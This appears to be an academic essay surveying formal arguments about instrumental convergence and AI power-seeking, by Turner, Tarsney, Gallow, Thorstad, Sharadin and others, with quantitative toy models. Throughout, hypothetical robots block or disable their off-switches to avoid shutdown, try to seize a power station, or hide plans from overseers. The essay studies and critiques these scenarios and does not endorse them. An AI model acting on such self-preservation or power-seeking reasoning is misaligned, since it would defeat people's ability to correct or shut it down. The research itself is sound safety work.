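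In their toy example, every region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it does not value. In a region it does value, it leaves at most one 0 and burns or converts the other 0s.

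The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial. The results depend heavily on their conditions. An agent can leave a region alone if taking its resources would use up more than they are worth, and the theorems do not establish how many goals and environments meet this condition. The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy. It represents survival only crudely, through states of the world in which none of the agent's actions has any effect.

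### Counting rearrangements of rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. In these processes, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards weighted less.

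Here, a comparison between two options holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states support the comparison as contradict it. For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the four rewards are all different. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18, whatever the four numbers are.

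Turner and colleagues also define a measure of power, called POWER. A state's POWER is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from that state onwards, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. It leaves out the reward at the starting step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two others has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

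They prove that if one state offers a copy of all of another's useful options, it has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward functions. Under further conditions on the environment's layout, keeping more options open is also optimal for most reward functions. Their shutdown result concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run. If such an agent could remain in any of several states, it tends not to end up in any particular one. It therefore tends to avoid the shutdown state, which it could never leave. In one Pac-Man position, going left kills the player, but the player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere. Going left is therefore a mistake for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

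The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a position with a POWER of 2/3. The first position gives access to an extra final state, but it is a detour for agents that want any of the others. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3.

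The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to learned policies, but they do not prove this.

### Agents with random utility functions

Tarsney wanted results that depend less on the form of the agent's goals or the layout of its environment. He represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent picks a branch, at others chance determines the branch, and every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies the agent's choices throughout the tree and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, and an agent that maximises expected utility values a position by the best lottery in that set.

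The agent's utility function is random, to represent an observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants. It assigns every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and its probability distribution must meet three conditions.

- *Symmetry*: exchanging the utilities of different outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, so the observer favours no outcome in advance.
- *Regularity*: the distribution rules nothing out. Every set of utility functions with a non-zero volume has a non-zero probability.
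- *Non-uniformity*: the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

Tarsney allows the utilities to be dependent or unevenly spread, so many distributions qualify. He assumes that an agent picks at random between two equally good options.

Any ranking of positions can then be convergent to one of three degrees, depending on how an agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. The relevant condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions above.

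### Four definitions of power

Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| Definition | Position A gives more power than position B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others as well | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery that B offers lies inside A's set and not on its edge | absolute |
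| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds once the outcomes in B's lotteries exchange labels | weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds once the outcomes in B's lotteries exchange labels | strict |

Under inclusion, no agent does worse by choosing A, because A also offers B's best lottery. For any lottery that only A offers, some utility function ranks it above everything in B, as do all sufficiently similar utility functions. By regularity, this group has positive probability, so the agent is more likely to choose A than B. Other agents gain nothing from the additional lotteries and choose between A and B at random, so the convergence is not absolute.

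Interiority removes those ties. Suppose that at B each of three outcomes has a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent does. At A, the agent can raise any one of them to 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for each of the others. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. An agent with any other preferences would also gain by raising the probability of the outcome it likes best. With the values above, the agent would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent of ending in the worst outcome to have this power at A instead of being at B.

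Tarsney uses this willingness to give something up for power to answer the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney admits that the proofs are elementary, but they establish more than which option an agent would choose when neither requires a sacrifice. A more serious limitation is that inclusion and interiority rarely apply, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and neither definition ranks such options.

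The permuted definitions apply more widely because they depend only on how much control an agent has, not on which outcomes it controls. A position that lets an agent choose between tea and coffee gives as much power, in this sense, as one that lets it choose between jazz and silence. But the convergence these definitions support is weaker. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If outcomes 1 and 2 exchange labels, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power. But compared with going up, both of those lotteries shift probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, so the agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2. By symmetry, this is no more likely than the reverse,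 so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

Permuted interiority restores strict convergence. Suppose B gives the three outcomes fixed probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, while A lets the agent make small adjustments in any direction around 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the probabilities at A were also fixed, agents would split evenly between A and B. Because A allows adjustments, agents that barely distinguish between outcomes 1 and 2 choose it, including some that would otherwise have chosen B, so more agents choose A than B. An agent that strongly prefers outcome 2 still chooses B, so the convergence is not absolute.

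### Survival, information and resources

Self-preservation is a special case of these results. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which Tarsney supposes produces the same lottery as being destroyed. Under this assumption, survival gives the agent at least as much power by inclusion, and usually more by interiority.

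That supposition is an idealisation, as he says, and it can fail when people react to whether the agent is running. Suppose the coffee robot's owner would buy a better one if the old one shut down, but not if it stayed on and stood idle in a corner. Shutting down would then give the old robot a lottery over outcomes that it could not get by staying on, and if it cared only about coffee, it might prefer to shut down.

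Similar reasoning applies to free information, since an agent that learns something can always act as it would have without that information. General resources such as money and computing power also fit the model if they help with every goal at once, although Tarsney thinks this requires more idealisation.

### Choices that power cannot rank

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair is even weakly convergent. This rules out the more useful option of measuring the power of any position with a number, such as the highest probability that the agent could give to an event, averaged over all events.

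His proof uses one pair of positions. With four outcomes, a "veto" position lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/3 for each of the others, and a "boost" position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent | Utilities | Veto is worth | Boost is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | one outcome 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
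| Hard to please | one outcome 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If the agent is certain to be easy to please, it will choose the veto, whichever outcome it dislikes. If it is certain to be hard to please, it will choose the boost. These two distributions are not regular, because each excludes all other kinds of utility function, but mixing in a tiny probability of the others makes them regular and hardly changes the result. A complete ranking has to put the veto at least as high as the boost, or the reverse. Either way, one of these distributions makes the agent more likely to choose the lower-ranked position.

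The example gives a reason to doubt that "power" is a single quantity that every agent wants more of. An agent content with almost any outcome wants protection against the worst one, while an agent that cares about a single rare outcome wants a better chance of getting it. If the four utilities were independent and uniform, exactly half of agents would choose the veto and the other half would choose the boost.

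Knowing how much power each option offers is more useful for predicting an agent's choice when the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. To an agent that maximises expected utility, no position is worth more than absolute power, and most are worth less. The value of a position changes smoothly with the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it offers, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

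How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what the agent already has. Suppose success would bring its best outcome, worth 1, and failure is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.2 will then attempt to gain absolute power if the chance of success is above 20 per cent, while one whose prospects are worth 0.9 needs a chance above 90 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects that we can learn little from convergence about agents in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is usually risky.

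One agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree, so each friend has absolute power over the order. One agent's power has to limit another's only when agents want different things and refuse to defer, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when that happens.

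### Outcomes that agents with most goals would intend

Turner and colleagues count an action as seeking power if it leads to a more powerful position, whatever the agent's reason for taking it. Tarsney's definitions also concern only which branch an agent chooses. Both would treat the robot that escaped human control while looking for better coffee the same as the robot that cut the wire to its switch. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention distinguishes the two robots, but it applies to one agent at a time.

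The two approaches can be combined. The definition and calculations that follow are new. Given a decision problem and a probability distribution over utility functions, an outcome is *intended under most goals* if an optimal agent with a utility function drawn from that distribution has a probability above one half of intending the outcome in at least one setting.

Suppose a household robot has time for one job: making coffee, delivering a parcel or sorting the laundry. Somebody will press its off-switch before it starts. The robot can block the switch, which lowers its utility by k. If it doesn't block the switch, it turns off and none of the jobs gets done, which is a fourth outcome. The utilities of the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

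Let M be the utility of the robot's favourite job, S the utility of being off, and k the utility lost by blocking the switch. Blocking the switch is worth M − k and leaving it alone is worth S, so the robot blocks it if M − S is greater than k. Any robot that blocks it intends to stay on. If the robot were sure to stay on anyway, leaving the switch alone would be worth M, at least as much as blocking it. Without that guarantee, leaving the switch alone is worth only S, which is less than M − k, so the guarantee is minimal.

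The share of robots that intend to stay on is therefore the probability that M − S exceeds k. If the favourite job is worth m, and m is greater than k, then S is low enough with probability m − k. For n jobs, the probability density of the highest utility is n × m^(n−1). Averaging m − k over all values of m between k and 1 gives

share = n/(n + 1) − k + k^(n+1)/(n + 1)

At zero cost, this is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. For three jobs, the robots divide as follows.

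| Cost of blocking (k) | Intend to stay on | Would prefer to be on, but not at this cost | Prefer to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 48% | 25% |

Staying on is thus intended under most goals at a cost of 0.1 but not at 0.5, and the majority disappears at about 0.25. At a cost of 0.1, staying on is therefore a convergent subgoal, while coffee, parcels and laundry are ordinary ones, because the 65 per cent divide equally among them and each is intended under only about 22 per cent of goals.

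An instrumental control incentive would be a poor substitute for intention here. Practically every robot in all three groups has one over whether it stays on, because staying on would change its utility, for better or worse. This includes the quarter of robots that would rather be off.

The robots also do not intend to have a wide range of options. When blocking the switch carries no penalty, a robot that wants to make coffee needs only to remain able to make it. If that were certain, the robot would have no reason to block the switch, whether or not it could also sort laundry. An observer who does not know the robot's goal can predict that it will probably value a position with many options, but the robot may value that position only for the one option that serves its goal.

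The share of robots that prefer to survive rises with the number of jobs. With one job, it is (1 − k)²/2, where k is the cost, so it is never a majority. At a cost of 0.1, it is 65 per cent with three jobs and 80 per cent with nine. However many jobs there are, it cannot exceed 1 − k, or 90 per cent at this cost, because some robots value being off almost as much as the best job anyone could offer them.

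Suppose someone presses the switch with probability q, and the robot cannot tell in advance whether they will. The robot loses k whenever it blocks the switch, but blocking helps only if the person presses it. The robot therefore blocks the switch if q × (M − S) is greater than k. The same formula applies with k/q in place of k, as long as k/q is no more than 1. If k/q is greater than 1, no robot blocks the switch.

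In the earlier coffee robot example, the probability of a press is q = 0.3 and the cost is k = 0.1, so k/q is 1/3. If random robots took its place, with three jobs to choose from, only 42 per cent would intend to stay on. The coffee robot does intend to, because it values coffee at 1 and being off at 0, the widest gap possible. Staying on can therefore be a subgoal for the coffee robot even though most goals would not lead a robot to intend it in the same situation.

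### What the percentages assume

These percentages depend on the distribution as much as on the situation. If exactly one of the four outcomes is worth 1 and the rest 0, with every outcome equally likely to be the good one, 75 per cent of the robots intend to stay on whenever the value lost by staying on is below 1. If exactly one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1, the share is 25 per cent, because only the robots for which being off is worth 0 can gain anything by staying on.

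Even a small penalty for blocking the switch can change how many of the easy-to-please robots stay on. With no penalty, a quarter of them strictly prefer to stay on and the rest are indifferent. If the indifferent ones choose at random, 62.5 per cent of all the robots stay on. Any penalty, however small, makes every indifferent robot leave the switch alone, and the figure falls to 25 per cent. The choices agents tend to make when neither option carries a penalty can therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if resisting shutdown carried one.

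Independence is another strong assumption, since similar outcomes usually have similar values. If robots wanted only to be busy and valued all three jobs equally, the jobs would count as one, and the share of robots that intend to stay on when blocking shutdown lowered utility by 0.1 would fall from 65 to about 40 per cent. The result also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If robots could choose among three ways of being shut down, with independent utilities, only half would intend to stay on even if blocking did not lower utility. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses this sensitivity to object to Turner and colleagues' way of counting states.

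The example also assumes that the robot knows what each action leads to, always chooses the best one, and has no preference about resisting people beyond the fixed cost k. Tarsney points out that an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power as such. If such aversions are possible, no subgoal can be absolutely convergent. But he thinks an observer who knows nothing about the agent should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

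People who observe a trained system know something about its goals, because developers choose what to reward and training changes the system in response. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they assume every rearrangement of rewards has equal weight. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though finding one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of future agents will be random or nearly so, and he allows that these agents may predictably have values that disincline them to seek power.

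Training could raise or lower the share of robots that intend to stay on. A system rewarded only for finished jobs may come to value being off at 0. If every robot did so and the utilities of the three jobs remained random, 99.9 per cent would intend to stay on even if doing so reduced their utility by 0.1. If training instead taught every robot to value shutdown on request at 0.8, the share would be 27 per cent.

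## From a useful subgoal to one that is pursued

Even if staying switched on and holding more resources would be useful to agents with most final goals, such agents might not pursue these things, or might not pursue them far enough to take control away from people. An argument from convergence to people losing control needs five steps.

| Step | Claim | Does the definition of intention help? |
|---|---|---|
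| 1. Usefulness | Achieving the subgoal would help agents with most final goals | No, because it covers one agent at a time |
| 2. Belief | The agent's own model includes this benefit | Yes, because the test uses that model |
| 3. Net gain | The benefit outweighs the costs, the risks and the agent's other values | Partly, because it takes the agent's values as given |
| 4. Reason | The subgoal is one of the agent's reasons for what it does | Yes, because this is what it defines |
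| 5. Degree | The agent pursues the subgoal far enough to disempower people | No, because it does not measure how far an agent goes |

Step 4 usually follows from steps 2 and 3. If resisting shutdown is the best option in the agent's own model only because it keeps the agent on, the agent intends to stay on. But people can also lose control when step 4 is false, as they did when the robot left for a better coffee machine.

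The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a leading version of the whole argument. As Thorstad restates it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070 powerful AI agents will be possible and affordable to build, and there will be strong incentives to build them. In this argument, aligned agents, which have the goals people want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity completely, which will be an existential catastrophe.

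The five steps spell out the part of this argument about seeking power. Carlsmith's own reason for that part, which Tarsney quotes, is that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". An agent with problematic objectives will therefore generally have incentives to gain and keep power, "other things equal". Most of the objections concern step 3, where other things may not be equal.

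### Having something and going after it

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that something would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some extent, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because they fear failing but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

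Even an agent without scruples may not pursue a useful subgoal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail. He warns that "will be incentivised" can mean either that success would be valuable to the agent or that the attempt would be rational. The instrumental control incentive defined earlier matches neither reading, because it also covers effects that the agent would rather avoid.

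Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire wealth and technology with so few drawbacks that it would pursue them anyway. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is guessing about its desires. This is only partly convincing, because the risk of failure depends on ability as well as desire, and a system that could run many copies of itself might get rich without giving up any time it wanted for something else.

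### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests the convergence claim on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Every possible world has the same expected value to her, values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it, and the value she gives one world is independent of the value she gives any other. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is therefore as likely to prefer one as the other. If resisting shutdown and accepting it each led straight to an outcome, with no further choices, she would be as likely to prefer resisting as accepting.

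He does find three biases. One is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if her values follow a normal distribution. An act that might lead to any of several worlds is worth an average of their values. Averages are less likely to be extreme, so such an act is less often the best option. In his illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance with a probability of about 38 per cent, the next with 33 per cent and the last with 29 per cent.

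In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose that keeping them would let her choose between two prizes later, while changing them would make her take the first. She changes them only if she values that result more than either result she could get by keeping them. If all three values are independent draws from one distribution, she changes her desires a third of the time.

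The last bias is towards options that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered a different prize each day for many days and can take only one, she will probably turn down the first, because it is unlikely to be better than all the others. The household robot that could do any of three jobs if it stayed on was in a similar position.

Gallow doubts that these biases make catastrophe likely. Eliminating people might leave more to chance, since nobody can easily predict how they would respond, and a world without other agents might offer fewer choices. A bias towards choices also does not always favour survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so she will probably play. He also points out that one outcome can be more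 likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

The roulette example depends on the safe option ending all further choices, whereas an agent that stays safe usually has more choices to make. The independence assumption is a deeper problem. Gallow describes worlds in enough detail to include what Sia chose, so getting coffee after disabling a switch and getting coffee after leaving it alone are different worlds. Under independence, knowing how much Sia values one doesn't help predict how much she values the other. But an agent that wants coffee values the two almost equally, which is why staying on is useful to it.

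Gallow includes the choice because real agents can care about how they get results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi might not want to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. But an agent whose preferences about methods were as strong as its preferences about results, and unrelated to them, would hardly have a goal in the ordinary sense. Tarsney, whose theorems concern outcomes alone, finds more convergence towards power. He also notes that Gallow and Thorstad show that the convergence claim lacks support but do not claim to have refuted it.

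Keeping one's goals is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, but Southan, Helena Ward and Semler reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. In an expected-utility model, however, the agent judges a change of goal by its present utility function, so a coffee robot that expects to lose interest in coffee expects less coffee and has a reason to prevent the change. Whether a real system would judge its future this way depends on how people build it. According to one reply to the paper, quoted on LessWrong, people plausibly will build such systems, because humans are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be a bit like that.

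### Compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If promoting a goal means making success more probable, there must be a baseline, and doing nothing cannot always be that baseline. In Sharadin's example, Artie will get a job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it cannot make success more probable than it would be if he did nothing.

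This makes some alarming claims harmless. Whatever a person wants, they almost always have a reason to cook and eat people *rather than* poison, but this matters only if those are their only options. Almost any agent also has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. That is dangerous only if moderate resources are unavailable, and Sharadin suggests that people could make them available by giving every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but many goals give an agent no such reason. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

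The reference set in the definition of intention, like Sharadin's "rather than", specifies the alternatives to which a choice is compared, as the example of the locked kitchen door showed. Saying that an agent "has a reason to seek power" is likewise incomplete without specifying the alternatives to seeking power.

A defender of convergence can accept all this. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the best of all its options, so the danger depends only on whether that option is harmful. Giving the agent a basic income would not protect anyone if it could do still better by taking everything.

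### The scale of the goal

Whether extreme resources are better than moderate ones depends largely on the size of the final goal. Sharadin credits Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, among others, with similar points. Convergence leads to danger only if an agent's goals are large enough to benefit from great power and the agent will pursue the means to extremes. In an example from Gallow, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology, and stopping to develop it would delay the milk.

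An invented example shows how much scale matters. One robot wants to deliver a single cup of coffee, and another wants to serve as many cups as possible and values each cup equally. Either can buy a spare battery or try to seize a power station. Trying to seize the station succeeds half the time, and if it fails, people switch the robot off for good before it has served any coffee.

| Situation | One-cup robot: chance of delivery | Many-cup robot: expected cups |
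|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.90 | 900 |
| Buys a spare battery | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| Already has the power station | 0.999 | 1,000,000 |
| Tries to seize the power station | 0.50 | 500,000 |

Both robots would be better off with the power station, as claimed in step 1. But the one-cup robot would try to seize it only if the chance of success were above 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1 per cent. The many-cup robot would try at any chance above 0.1 per cent.

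Other values also affect the two robots very differently. Suppose each robot cares about the people who depend on the station, and so assigns a penalty to any attempt to seize it. Even if success were certain, the one-cup robot would gain only 0.009 of a cup over buying a battery, so a penalty of a hundredth of a cup would stop it. The many-cup robot would gain 499,000 cups on average even with an even chance of success, so the penalty would have to be larger than that.

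Sharadin gives two answers to the problem of open-ended goals like the many-cup robot's. First, nobody has shown that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. Second, even if extreme resources would help, *acquiring* them is harder than acquiring moderate ones and can fail in worse ways. The table supports the second answer for small goals, but if a goal is large enough, even a small chance of success can justify the attempt.

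The first answer leaves open the empirical question of whether AI systems will develop large-scale goals. Developers train systems mostly on tasks far smaller than running a company for ten years, so training does not directly select for goals on that scale. But goals learned on small tasks may extend to larger ones, and businesses have reason to want systems that can manage long projects. Limits on what an agent values would help. If the many-cup robot did not care about any cup after the 1,100th, a successful attempt would be worth 1,100. An even chance of success would then be worth only 550, so the robot would buy the battery.

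### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

Many people argue that misalignment will lead to catastrophic power-seeking because people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would pursue certain things far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that the two premises need different senses of "misaligned". A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The second premise holds only if an agent cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment. He calls the latter "rapid swamping". The many-cup robot is an example, since even a penalty of 100,000 cups would not stop it.

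Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such agents. Designers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent whose reward depended on seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants. A goal may also generalise badly. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. And people may fail to notice that a system's goals are wrong. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will escape detection, but he says no existing example of bad generalisation comes close to what the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

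He also argues that language models understand moral reasons well enough to avoid crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario adapted from Russell, it refused and explained why. This is good evidence that the model can represent the relevant reasons, which bears on step 2. It is weaker evidence about step 3, because refusing in conversation doesn't require the model to give up any progress towards its goal. An agent could identify exactly what people think is wrong and still give it little weight when it acts, so experiments on systems' actual behaviour matter here.

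As Tarsney sets it out, the argument requires only that developers cannot be very confident before deployment that a system is free of misalignment. It does not require misalignment to be likely in every system.

Thorstad objects that the theorems count possible values without accounting for how an agent would come to have them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives an assignment that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more that favour crime. The number of such assignments does not show that he is honest only by luck, or that an AI system reliably trained to accept shutdown would do so only by luck.

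He makes the same point by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Turner and colleagues' method of counting states implies that most agents would tend to go there. Either people could remove the threat by building a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

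These objections show that the theorems alone are not enough to predict behaviour. They do not show that training will make systems safer than random ones, and the household robots showed that training could also make them less safe.

Another defence of Carlsmith's argument is that its premise is weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people, not that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power. Even a few such systems could be a threat, just as a bank needs guards even if nearly everyone is honest. But with this weaker premise, the argument depends more on step 5, because a few power-seeking systems would have to overcome everybody else, including the other AI systems. Carlsmith also needs misaligned agents to be much easier to build than aligned ones, and Thorstad notes that convergence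 is one of the leading arguments for that premise too.

### Are subgoals safer than final goals?

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes instrumental goals as a source of restraint. ("Terminal" means "final".) Its example is a restaurant where baking a cake is one instrumental goal among many. Other tasks also need clean plates, empty counter space and money, so a cook who wants the restaurant to do well should not use them all up on one cake. The cook also has reason to be predictable and to let others see what is going on.

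Wentworth and Lorell say these constraints sound a lot like corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. *Simplifying Corrigibility* lists some minimum requirements from a 2015 paper, including that an agent shuts down when properly asked and does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

A robot that seeks beans only to make coffee has no reason to get them in a way that destroys the coffee machine, while a robot that valued beans for their own sake might not care about the machine. However, the first robot has a reason to protect only the things that the rest of its plan needs.

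Suppose the coffee robot relies on its owner for beans, and if it disables its switch, the owner will, with probability *w*, refuse to supply them. Disabling the switch is then worth (1 − *w*) − 0.1, while leaving it alone is still worth 0.7, so the robot leaves the switch alone if *w* is above 0.2. Now suppose the robot learns to order its own beans. Its final goal has not changed, but the owner's refusal no longer matters, so disabling the switch is worth 0.9 again and the robot disables it.

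Openness depends on the same condition. A system that needs people to carry out later steps has reason to keep them informed. If it needs only copies of itself, it has reason to inform them, and perhaps to hide the plan from people who might interfere. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Bostrom warns of a machine that calculates pi and treats people well as long as this yields the most digits. Its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

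Wentworth and Lorell's idea is more promising as a design aim. Developers might train a system to treat every task as part of people's larger plan, the rest of which it cannot foresee. The system would then leave room for people's other goals whether or not it needed their help. But it would have to value that larger plan for its own sake, so developers would again face the problem of giving it the right final goal.

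Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, proposes making it an AI's only goal, according to Robert Wiblin's notes to an interview recorded in October 2025. Harms thinks other approaches have tended to treat corrigibility as a constraint on goals such as making the world good, and that those goals still give the AI reasons to resist shutdown. He says essentially nobody has tested his proposal in practice.

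### From an agent's power to people's loss of it

An agent can seek power without taking it from people. Turner and colleagues count an agent as having power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

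Tarsney describes three ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. The agent might succeed and leave humanity without power, which could be a catastrophe in itself. It might use its power for a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or the best way to gain power might be to kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten the agent.

The definition of intention separates these cases, although it doesn't show how likely any of them is. An agent that kills people to stop them from interfering intends their loss of control, because it would have no reason to kill them if they could credibly promise never to interfere. An agent that turns their farmland into paperclips may not intend that loss, because it would take the land even if they could make such a promise. When an agent ends up with power that people used to have, whether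 it intended their loss of power depends on whether its plan required that loss or only required something they happened to control.

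## Inferring an intention from behaviour

Whether an agent's plan required people to lose control depends on its beliefs and values, which nobody can read directly from a trained system. But an investigator can change the agent's situation and observe what it does. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) gives the example of a fireplace, which produces both heat and light. If people stop lighting fires when the room is already warm, but light them as readily in bright rooms as in dark ones, they light them for the heat. Compagno traces the idea to Anscombe, who observed that telling someone "it will happen whether you do P or not" in some way contradicts the intention with which they do P.

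### The behavioural definition

Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a definition that does not mention utility. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes an intervention on the causal model and returns the policy the agent would follow under that intervention. Without an intervention, the oracle returns the agent's ordinary policy, π. The causal model here describes the agent's actual environment, not its beliefs, and need not contain utility variables.

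The agent *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome in a setting if the oracle returns a different policy when that outcome is guaranteed there, possibly along with other outcomes and in other settings. This definition uses the same guarantees and minimality condition as the subjective definition, but replaces the comparison of expected utilities with an observable change of policy.

The coffee robot normally disables its off switch. If an engineer fits a device that keeps the robot running even when somebody presses the switch, the robot does not disable the switch. An observer who knew nothing about the coffee could conclude that the robot had disabled the switch to stay on.

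The robot has to know about the device before it chooses. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes that an agent learns of before it selects a policy from changes that come afterwards, when it can no longer adapt. If the engineer fitted the device secretly, the robot would disable its switch as before, and the observer would wrongly conclude that staying on was not its reason.

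### When the two definitions agree

A policy oracle is *robustly optimal* if the policy it returns maximises expected utility under every intervention. Ward and colleagues prove that for such an agent the behavioural and subjective definitions of intention are equivalent, provided the agent follows π instead of an alternative only when π yields strictly more expected utility.

To see why, suppose the agent switches from π to an alternative policy once an outcome is guaranteed. The guarantee fixes the outcome at the value it would have had under π, so it does not change how good π is. Since the agent is optimal, the alternative must now be at least as good as π, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose the guarantee makes the alternative at least as good as π. If the alternative is better, an optimal agent must switch. If the two are equally good, optimality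 does not require a switch, but the tie-breaking condition does.

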